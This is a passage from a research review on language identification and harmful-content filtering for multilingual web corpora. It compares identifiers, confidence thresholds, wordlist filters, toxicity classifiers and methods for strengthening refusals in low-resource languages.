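For Ahirani, a language of western India, the neural identifier kept 13.4% of the crawl and raised precision from 49.1% to 96.4%. It therefore kept about 26% of the genuine Ahirani (0.134 × 96.4 / 49.1).

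| Label and method | Recall on clean sentences | Estimated recall on the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, neural identifier | 99% | 96% |
| Twi, known-word rule | 100% | 85% |
| Bhojpuri, neural identifier | 99% | 62% |
| Ahirani, neural identifier | 99% | 26% |
| Oromo, known-word rule | 98% | 16% |

Some samples had only 100 sentences, so the estimates are rough, and the true figure for Oromo could be anywhere from under 10% to about half. Even so, a filter that keeps nearly every clean sentence can evidently lose most of a language's real web text.

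For their final dataset, Caswell and colleagues applied the known-word rule with longer lists, then the neural identifier. Outside the 100 largest languages, the neural identifier reduced the dataset from 3.2 billion sentences to 600 million. The median number of sentences per language fell from 970,000 to 100,000.

### A confidence threshold for each language

Discarding documents with low confidence scores is cheaper than running a second identifier. Written as a formula, FineWeb2's rule for setting each language's threshold is:

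threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

Here are two invented labels with five documents each:

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Median | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Median − standard deviation | 0.74 | −0.09 |
| Threshold | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Documents removed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

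Swahili resembles label B. Half the Swahili documents scored below 0.186, so the formula gave the minimum threshold of 0.3, which removed 64.2% of the Swahili documents. Penedo and colleagues trained a model on the rest. It did better than a model trained on all the documents, but no better than one trained after removing only 50% of them.

The formula gave a threshold in or very near the best range for seven of the nine test languages. For Hindi it gave 0.68, which removes more than 20% of the documents, although Hindi models did best when the threshold removed 5% to 10%. The difference in scores was at most half a point, so the lost Hindi text may have mattered little.

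### FineWeb2's contamination filter

A threshold cannot remove text that the identifier labels wrongly with high confidence. FineWeb2 therefore adds a wordlist filter for labels that look contaminated. It chooses words by their affinity to a language:

affinity = number of times the word appears in that language's text / number of times it appears in all languages' text

Words with an affinity above 0.85 go on the list. If "wetin" appeared 900 times in Pidgin text and 100 times in everything else, its affinity would be 0.9. The developers used 10,000 random documents per label to decide which labels needed the filter.

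Affinity uses raw counts, which puts languages with little text at a disadvantage. If a word is equally common in two languages but one has ten times as much text, the smaller language gets an affinity of only 0.09. This probably helps explain why the list for Nigerian Pidgin was so short that filtering with it removed many genuine pages.

To recover such pages, Penedo and colleagues kept any page that failed the wordlist check if its web address contained a term related to the language. For Nigerian Pidgin, the terms include "pcm" (the language's code), "pidgin", "naija", "nigeria" and ".ng". This step recovered articles from the BBC's Pidgin service and the Pidgin Wikipedia, but it would also keep an English article from a Nigerian newspaper if the identifier had labelled it Pidgin.

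Native speakers checked the result on 2,000 documents for each of three labels:

| Label | Precision before | Precision after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Gilaki, a language of northern Iran | 2% | 27% | 95% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 2% | 4% | 89% |

The filter lost few genuine documents but left two of the three corpora mostly in the wrong language. In the Moroccan Arabic sample, it kept about 750 documents, only 31 of them in Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues blame the identifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly. Requiring several listed words per document would raise precision, but the number would need tuning for each language, and recall could fall.

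Recall can also be much worse than in this audit, as it probably was for the creole corpora that *KréyoLID* examined.

### Labels for noise and unknown scripts

An identifier makes fewer errors of this kind if it can assign a label that doesn't name a language. Kargaran and colleagues gave version 3 of GlotLID 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts in which they had no reliable text. They trained each label on 100,000 generated "sentences" of random characters from its script. GlotLID can then recognise the script and reject the page instead of assigning it a language.

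They also added labels for six kinds of noise, including misrendered PDFs, letters separated by spaces, image files opened as text, and text in the wrong encoding. Some of the training examples for these labels were easy to make. They found the rest by searching Google for typical strings of garbage, such as a row of accented vowels.

Kargaran and colleagues used this identifier to build GlotCC. They removed any document in which at least 60% of the lines had a different label from the document as a whole, along with lists, repetitive text and other likely noise. They then inspected up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. The share of pages in the right language averaged 93% across languages, with a median of 100%.

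These figures may be a little high, because the researchers were not native speakers of most of the languages and left out those they could not identify. They relied on clues such as web addresses and country flags. The corpus is also tiny for most languages, partly because it draws on little more than one Common Crawl snapshot. The median label has 14 documents, and 926 of the 1,275 labels have fewer than 100. Removing inconsistent documents also discards pages on which people mix languages, as many multilingual speakers do.

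An identifier that covers more languages can recover text as well as reject it. Kargaran and colleagues ran the same pipeline with GlotLID and with an older identifier that covers about 200 languages, then examined 20 pages with rare labels on which the two disagreed. GlotLID was right on 13 pages, including 10 to which the older identifier had assigned no language. The older identifier was right on 5.

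### Contrastive training

Many identifiers learn some languages only from the Bible, and adding more labels does not solve this. Foroutan and colleagues designed ConLID to separate the language of a text from its subject and style. It uses the same kind of n-gram averages as fastText but adds a second training goal, contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of texts in the same language closer together and those of texts in different languages further apart.

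For each text, the extra loss is:

loss = −log(S / (S + D))

S is the sum of e^(similarity/τ) over texts in the same language, and D is the same sum over texts in other languages. The constant τ controls how much weight the closest texts get. Suppose τ = 1 and a Swahili Bible verse has a similarity of 1 to a Swahili news report and 2 to a Kinyarwanda Bible verse. Then S / (S + D) is e / (e + e²), or 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two similarities, the ratio rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

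The method needs many texts to compare, but each training step uses only 128, far fewer than the 2,099 languages. ConLID therefore keeps the previous 2,048 texts in memory and compares each new text with those too. Without this memory, contrastive training did not significantly improve results.

On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the average F1 score rose by 3.2 points, from 73.8 to 77.0, for 30 languages with little training text, and by 0.7 points for the other 330. For 95 languages with only Bible text, it rose by 1.9 points. A version that deliberately compared Bible verses across languages did slightly worse overall than the simpler version.

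ConLID does not reduce coverage, but it may do little for the smallest corpora. Its average false positive rate on this test was 0.0217%, compared with 0.0222% for the same identifier without contrastive training. For a very rare language, precision on a crawl depends mainly on that rate, so precision would barely change.

### OpenLID-v3 and agreement between identifiers

Fedorova and colleagues repaired specific faults in OpenLID. In version 3, they added labels for Serbian in Latin script, Francoprovençal and non-language text. They also merged the labels for languages that OpenLID often confused, including eight varieties of Arabic. Merging removes errors between the varieties, but a developer can no longer use the label to collect Moroccan Arabic separately.

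Adding a missing label can help a lot. On texts by Twitter users from the region, version 2 labelled 80% of the non-Bosnian users as Bosnian, while version 3 mislabelled only 23% this way. Version 3 still recognised just 31% of the Serbian users. A second classifier trained only to separate related languages did not significantly improve results on two standard test sets, and Fedorova and colleagues suggest that better training data would help more.

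A further test combined OpenLID-v3 with GlotLID and kept a text only if both gave it the same label. The table shows the results on FastSpell, a test set of web text in closely related languages, and on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Test and identifier | False positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpell, OpenLID-v3 | 0.25% | 95.7% | 89.6% |
| FastSpell, GlotLID | 0.35% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
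| FastSpell, both agree | 0.15% | 97.1% | 87.8% |
| Declaration, OpenLID-v3 | 0.015% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Declaration, GlotLID | 0.009% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Declaration, both agree | 0.005% | 98.1% | 94.6% |

Requiring the two identifiers to agree gave the lowest false positive rate on both tests and on FLORES+. This could matter a lot for a rare language, since halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision when almost all of a corpus is mislabeled. But it did not always give the best average precision, possibly because precision collapses for a language whose label the two identifiers hardly ever agree on.

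The average loss of recall is small, but the loss is large for certain languages. Requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian texts in a test of Italian regional languages. The two identifiers never agreed on the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, so the combination removed them all. Version 4.0 of the HPLT dataset nevertheless uses this method because it had the lowest false positive rates.

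### When a small clean corpus is worse than a large dirty one

Kreutzer and colleagues measured the trade-off on some of the noisy corpora from their audit. Filtering with a neural identifier raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. In a corpus of 100,000 lines with exactly these results, the filter would keep about 3,100 of the 13,800 genuine lines, along with 4,000 wrong ones.

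Whether this is an improvement depends on how the developer uses the corpus. Let r be the share of genuine text that the filter keeps, p the precision before filtering and q the precision after. Let a be the sampling power, the exponent that determines how much extra weight small languages get. If the language is a small part of the training data, filtering multiplies the model's training on genuine text by:

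r^a × (q / p)^(1 − a)

With r = 0.225, p = 0.138 and q = 0.439, the results are:

| Sampling power | Training on genuine text, compared with the unfiltered corpus |
|---|---|
| 1 (natural proportions) | 23% |
| 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 144% |

When languages are sampled in their natural proportions, filtering removes more than three quarters of the genuine text the model would see in the language. The larger unfiltered corpus is then probably better, unless the mislabeled text does serious harm. At a sampling power of 0.3, the model trains on more genuine text after filtering, but that text is less varied, and each remaining line appears about six times as often. A limit on how often lines can repeat could cancel the gain in genuine text.

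How strict a filter should be also depends on the kind of wrong text. Garbled PDFs don't help a model, so removing them is worth losing some correctly labeled text. Hindi in a Bhojpuri corpus may help the model with Bhojpuri, since the languages share so many words. A strict filter is a poor choice there unless the developer needs the model to write pure Bhojpuri.

Filters can also remove some styles of writing more than others. Fedorova and colleagues examined 50 Croatian parliamentary speeches that their combined identifier had not labelled as Croatian, Bosnian or Serbian. In 64% of them, the likely cause was colloquial or ungrammatical speech, such as long run-on sentences. People often write to chatbots in a similar style, so a model trained without it might respond poorly to real requests, including harmful ones. No one has measured whether this happens.

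### Labelling by native speakers

People can recognise much of the text that confuses identifiers, and they could check every line of a small corpus. In the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, a native English speaker checked 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes. At that speed, reading all 326,000 sentences of mC4's Shona corpus would take about 110 hours. But volunteers who did not know a language sometimes needed two hours for 100 sentences, and at that rate the Shona corpus would take about 6,500 hours. Kargaran and colleagues describe finding native speakers as the bottleneck in checking a corpus like GlotCC.

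Speakers' time is probably better spent on a wordlist than on individual sentences. In early experiments, Caswell and colleagues found that a hand-picked list of distinctive words looked promising for Nigerian Pidgin, which is difficult for automatic methods. Speakers could also read a sample of the documents that a filter removes to check for lost genuine text, which a precision score does not measure.

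### No tests of safety

None of these studies tested whether better labels make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. Most evaluated only the labels. Kargaran and colleagues did not train a language model on GlotCC, partly because most minority languages have no tests for evaluating such a model.

Penedo and colleagues trained models, but their 84 tests measured capability, and they acknowledge that the tests do not cover attributes such as bias. Because they only pretrained these models, they could not measure the effect of safety training. They published FineWeb2 both before and after its quality and contamination filters, so other researchers could use the two versions to test how the filters affect refusals.

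## Which filters remove harmful text and bad safety examples across languages?

A page with the right language label can still be abusive or pornographic, and a safety example in the right language can still weaken a model's refusals. Developers therefore need filters for harm as well as for language. Only some harm filters depend on the language label. So far, the largest measured improvements in refusals have come from adding safety examples in more languages, not from removing text.

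### Three ways to classify harmful text

A developer can train a separate classifier for each language, as the Apertus team did for nine languages. They can also use one multilingual classifier, or translate every text into English and use an English classifier.

A multilingual classifier usually does not need a language label, unlike separate classifiers for each language. It builds on a network already trained on many languages, so a developer can train it on toxic comments in one language and apply it to others. One free classifier nominally covers 102 languages, although its toxicity training data were English comments.

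Translating text into English before filtering it requires a good translator but no toxic examples in the original language. Some translation models, such as Meta's NLLB, require the developer to specify the source language, so a wrong label can spoil the translation. A general language model can be prompted to translate the text into English without a language label.

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) compared translating text before classifying it with classifying it directly, in 17 languages. Their ten datasets contained comments and posts that people had labelled as toxic or not, and they used AUC to measure how well each method separated the two.

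| Training data of the direct classifier | Languages compared | Translation did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Another language or another kind of text | 16 | 13 |
| Text from the same collection as the test | 7 | 3 |

Translation is therefore a good first choice if nobody has labelled toxic text in the language. A classifier trained on closely matching text is usually better, but few languages have one.

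The figure of 13 out of 16 probably overstates translation's advantage a little, because the researchers compared the best result from each method and translation had more combinations of programs to choose from. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translation did better in 12 languages.

Translation helped more in languages with better translators and more web text, so it helped least where developers have the fewest alternatives. Lemofouet and colleagues are too optimistic when they describe translation as always better for most low-resource languages. Even Amharic, the smallest language in the test, has about 280,000 documents in FineWeb2, roughly 26 times the average for the 273 low-resource labels that Foroutan and colleagues studied. The results may therefore not apply to the languages with the worst labels.

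A safety-trained translator may also refuse to translate the texts that a harm filter needs to catch, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the study. Fine-tuning it for translation reduced refusals in every language and improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17, mostly those with more text. Detection got worse in some low-resource languages.

Bell and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge toxicity. In six of seven lower-resource languages, it did better on English translations than on the original text. An ordinary English classifier applied to the translations also beat Llama in six of the seven. Newer language models may be better judges.

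### A filter trained only on harmful text

Comments and posts are very different from web pages, so a classifier that works on one can fail on the other. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on about 80,000 tweets and ran them on a gigabyte of English web text from OSCAR. One had an F1 score of 89% on tweets but flagged 75% of the web documents as harmful, although only 23 of them had a tag for adult content.

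The researchers then tried a method based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is about 5.6. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001, the perplexity is about 316.

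Earlier pipelines trained a small model on clean text such as Wikipedia and removed pages with high perplexity. Jansen and colleagues instead trained a small model only on pages tagged as adult content and flagged pages with low perplexity, since these resemble the adult pages. A perplexity threshold of 13.51 worked best on their validation data.

| Filter | Seconds per gigabyte | Share of web text flagged |
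|---|---|---|
| fastText, trained on tweets | 42 | 75% |
| DistilBERT, a small Transformer, trained on tweets | 23,529 | 79% |
| fastText, trained on adult web pages and harmless text | 44 | 65% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | about 50 | 1% |

The perplexity filter flagged a much more plausible share of the web, and its F1 score on test data was 99%. But the harmless test documents came from sources such as Wikipedia and company emails, which are easy to tell apart from adult web pages. On a part of OSCAR not used for training, the filter caught only 4 of the 31 documents already tagged as adult. It also flagged 1,225 untagged documents, and Jansen and colleagues do not report checking how many of those were harmful. With a threshold as low as 13.51, the filter may mainly flag near-copies of its training pages.

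The method needs language labels in practice, although the formula does not use them. A model trained on adult pages in Swahili would give an English adult page a high perplexity, so the filter would keep the page. The developer therefore needs a separate model for each language, trained on adult pages in that language, and a language label for each page to choose the right model. Jansen and colleagues suggest that 35 of OSCAR's languages have enough tagged text, but they tested only English.

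A developer could run all 35 models on each page instead of labelling it. At 50 seconds per gigabyte for each model, this would take about half an hour per gigabyte, compared with six and a half hours for DistilBERT. The training pages would still need correct labels.

These speeds also show why translation is hard to use on a whole crawl. For the 20 terabytes of FineWeb2, one perplexity filter would need about 12 days on a similar machine, and DistilBERT about 15 years. Translation would probably take even longer, because the translator has to write out every page. Developers can divide the work among many machines, but they still have to pay for it. Translation is more practical for a small corpus or for pages that a faster filter has already flagged as suspicious.

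### Filters for translated safety examples

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than crawls, so developers can have a large language model check every example. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) did this for a Hindi model with 4 billion parameters in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. They translated English instructions and preference examples with either Llama 3.1 405B or Google's translation service. A second language model then scored each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, natural phrasing, terminology and formatting. The researchers kept only translations that scored 5 on all five criteria, then checked that each answer still fitted its question.

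This check compares the translation with the English original, so it should catch text left in English without needing a separate language identifier. The back-translation filter in *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus* (2024), an earlier Hindi project, can miss such text. But the newer check only works if the judge handles the language well, which is more likely for Hindi than for Dagbani.

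The filter discarded about half the data, with mixed effects on the finished model:

| Translator | Hindi data | Open questions (out of 5) | Maths | Following instructions | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Filtered | 4.37 | 43.4% | 55.5% | 4.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Unfiltered | 4.39 | 44.3% | 57.1% | 4.51 |
| Google | Filtered | 4.37 | 43.4% | 55.7% | 4.62 |
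| Google | Unfiltered | 4.24 | 43.6% | 58.8% | 5.01 |

Filtering made training cheaper but did not clearly improve the model. The conversation test had only 40 prompts, so the differences in its results may be noise.

These results are also weaker than Lemofouet and colleagues suggest in their summary. With the Llama translations, the 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones on three of the four tests, but with Google's translations they did so on only one.

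None of the tests measured refusals, and a quality filter could make the model refuse less often. About 5% of the examples contained unsafe material, which the researchers included so that the model would learn to refuse. They translated these examples with Google's service because language models often decline to translate such requests. The filter rejected more of Google's translations than of Llama's. The check on answers also scored helpfulness, which could give refusals low scores. A developer who uses a filter like this should count how many refusals remain after filtering.

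### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers can make a model less safe, as the Portuguese and Korean experiments described earlier showed. A toxicity filter cannot find the examples responsible, because there is nothing toxic in them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, developed a method called LARF that looks for them using the model's internal activations. It has three steps:

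1. Find the layer with the most influence on refusals. The researchers strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, then counted how many harmless requests the model wrongly refused. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the largest effect.
2. Record that layer's activations for harmful requests followed by refusals, and for the same requests followed by harmful answers. Average each group.
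3. Score every fine-tuning example by its similarity to the harmful-answer average minus its similarity to the refusal average. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

In an invented example, a recipe with twelve numbered steps has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmful answers and 0.4 to the refusals, so it scores 0.2. A one-line answer about the capital of France has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5, so it scores −0.1. LARF would remove the recipe first.

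The real high-scoring examples often resembled the recipe. In a standard dataset called Alpaca, more than half of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were point-by-point answers, compared with 28% overall. Li and colleagues suggest that training on long lists makes a model less likely to refuse because refusals are usually short.

The scores identify risky examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its harmful compliance rate from 3.5% to 39%, while fine-tuning it on 1,000 random examples raised the rate to 18.5%.

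Removing such examples from a normal dataset had a much smaller effect. The researchers took 10,000 examples of each type and removed 2,000, either at random or by LARF score. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received answers with the highest harmfulness grade, first after random removal and then after removal by LARF score.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
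|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.3% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
| Medical questions | 29.3% → 28.8% | 11.0% → 10.3% | 25.8% → 20.5% |
| Maths | 18.8% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.3% → 25.5% |

The average fall was less than 3 percentage points, but scoring Alpaca took only half an hour on one graphics processor, and removing the examples barely changed the models' performance on the tasks.

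The fine-tuning data and harm tests in these experiments were in English, so it is unclear whether LARF works in other languages. It needs no language labels, which would be useful for a mixed-language dataset. But Oppong and colleagues found that very little of the English harm signal remained in four African languages, so averages based on English examples might score Hausa or Twi examples poorly. Averages from several languages might work better.

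### Adding safety behaviour instead

Filtering can stop bad examples from weakening a model's refusals, but it cannot teach the model to refuse in a new language. Developers can do that by adding safety examples or transferring safety behaviour from another model.

Examples that native speakers write or check can cover local harms that translations miss. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several projects of this kind, mostly for guard models, which are separate classifiers that check requests and answers. CultureGuard used language models to generate 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages, which native speakers validated. The resulting guard model did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a guard model for Singapore, became less accurate when its developers added simple translations to its training data.

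#### Training the English refusal pathway

Translated examples can still help a lot. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) paired harmful requests with refusals in English, translated the pairs into other languages, and used them to train a small part of each model.

To choose that part, they first looked for neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together or if changing one changed the other. They called the result a safety pathway and found one for each language.

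Part of the English pathway also appeared in other languages' pathways. Suppressing this shared part in Llama 3.1 8B raised harmful compliance on one test from 31% to 53%, while suppressing a random set of the same size had almost no effect.

The overlap between languages inspired the method, but the researchers trained the whole English pathway, not just the shared part. This pathway made up less than 1% of each model's parameters. The table shows harmful compliance rates on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, before and after training.

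| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% → 1.3% | 2.5% → 1.3% |
| Chinese | 20.3% → 3.2% | 9.5% → 1.6% |
| Korean | 52.4% → 2.0% | 14.6% → 1.6% |
| Bengali | 49.5% → 10.8% | 20.3% → 4.1% |
| Swahili | 37.8% → 5.7% | 14.6% → 2.9% |

In Llama, the gap between Bengali and English shrank from 35 percentage points to less than 10 without any change to the pretraining text.

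It is less clear how much the choice of pathway matters. In a further comparison, the researchers trained different sets of parameters and averaged the results over 12 languages:

| Parameters trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| A random set as small as the pathway | 9.0% | 9.6% | 26.9% |
| All | 8.9% | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA, a common cheap method) | 5.9% | 2.5% | 24.9% |
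| The English safety pathway | 5.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% |

For Llama, the examples seem to account for most of the improvement, since training a random set of parameters also removed most of the harmful compliance. For Gemma, LoRA did as well as the pathway. The pathway had a large advantage only in Qwen, and the size of Qwen's improvement is uncertain because another comparison in the paper gives the untrained model a harmful compliance rate of 15.2% instead of 28.1%.

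English examples alone produced much of the improvement in Gemma. Its average rate across languages fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with only English examples and to 2.3% with examples in all the languages. Qwen's rate was 23.4% with only English examples and 8.3% with examples in all the languages.

The researchers also tested Gemma on languages they had left out of its training. Harmful compliance fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Bengali started at 20.3% in the main comparison, so differences of a few points may not mean much. GPT-4o graded all the answers and may be less accurate in some languages than others.

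Training did not cause a general rise in needless refusals. On XSTest, an English set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. Miao and colleagues also found refusal rates below 0.6% on a multilingual knowledge test. But ordinary knowledge questions rarely sound dangerous, so this is a weak test of over-refusal outside English.

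#### Merging two models

Another way to add safety behaviour is to merge a language-specific model with a safety-trained one. Zamir and colleagues did this with their Chichewa and Māori models. They had started from a version of Gemma 3 without its instruction and safety training, so their models lacked Gemma's usual safeguards. Merging adds the changes from both kinds of training to the original weights:

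merged = original + 0.4 × (changes from Google's training) + 0.6 × (changes from Chichewa training)

If a weight is 1.0 in the original model, 1.5 after Google's training and 0.8 after Chichewa training, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08.

On a test of recognising toxic statements, Google's own 4-billion-parameter model scored 81.5. The Chichewa model scored 42.5 before merging, even though a language model had removed toxic material from its extra pretraining text, and 77.6 afterwards. So cleaning that text did not replace safety training. The safety tests were all in English, so they do not show whether the merged model refuses harmful requests in Chichewa.

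### Dialect and minority speech

Harm filters can delete harmless text, and some groups may lose much more of it than others. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) warn that classifiers can mistake dialect, local idioms and reclaimed slurs for abuse. Much of the classifiers' training data reflects English or majority norms, and datasets often reduce annotators' disagreements to a single label. The survey cites Stranisci and Hardmeier, who argue that harmful-content filters leave vulnerable groups even less represented in training data.

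Dan and colleagues do not give removal rates for any dialect, so their survey does not show how large the loss is. A filter that deletes a small share of a corpus can delete a large share of one dialect. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 100,000 of them in a dialect, and a filter removes the 5% with the highest toxicity scores. If half of the 50,000 deleted documents are in the dialect, the filter removes 25% of the dialect's documents but less than 3% of the other documents.

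Filters can remove far too much text, even in standard English. Deleting everything flagged by the classifiers that Jansen and colleagues used would have removed between 65% and 79% of the web text. The share would probably be even higher for unfamiliar dialects.

A perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia removes text that is unlike Wikipedia, which could include most informal dialect. A filter trained on adult pages keeps text that is unlike those pages, so it should delete less dialect by mistake but miss more abuse written in dialect.

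A translator may turn a friendly insult into a hostile one, or a local slur into a neutral word. Texts that mix languages are especially hard to translate, and a language filter may already have removed many of them.

### Does a model need to see harmful text?

Even a perfectly accurate filter, by removing all abuse and discussion of violence from a Hausa corpus, could keep a model from learning the Hausa words it needs to recognise a harmful request. This could matter more in small languages, where the model has little other text to learn those words from.

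The 5% of unsafe material that Paul and colleagues kept in their Hindi data reflects a similar idea but offers only indirect support. They used that material in fine-tuning, where a harmful request comes with an example refusal. An abusive web page in a pretraining corpus has no such example, and could teach a model to produce abuse as well as to recognise it. Paul and colleagues also did not train a second model without the unsafe examples, so their results do not show what those examples contributed.

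A developer could remove the worst material from pretraining and then use safety training to teach the model to recognise harmful requests. Researchers could test this in Hausa by pretraining one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, giving both the same safety training, and comparing their answers to harmful and harmless requests.
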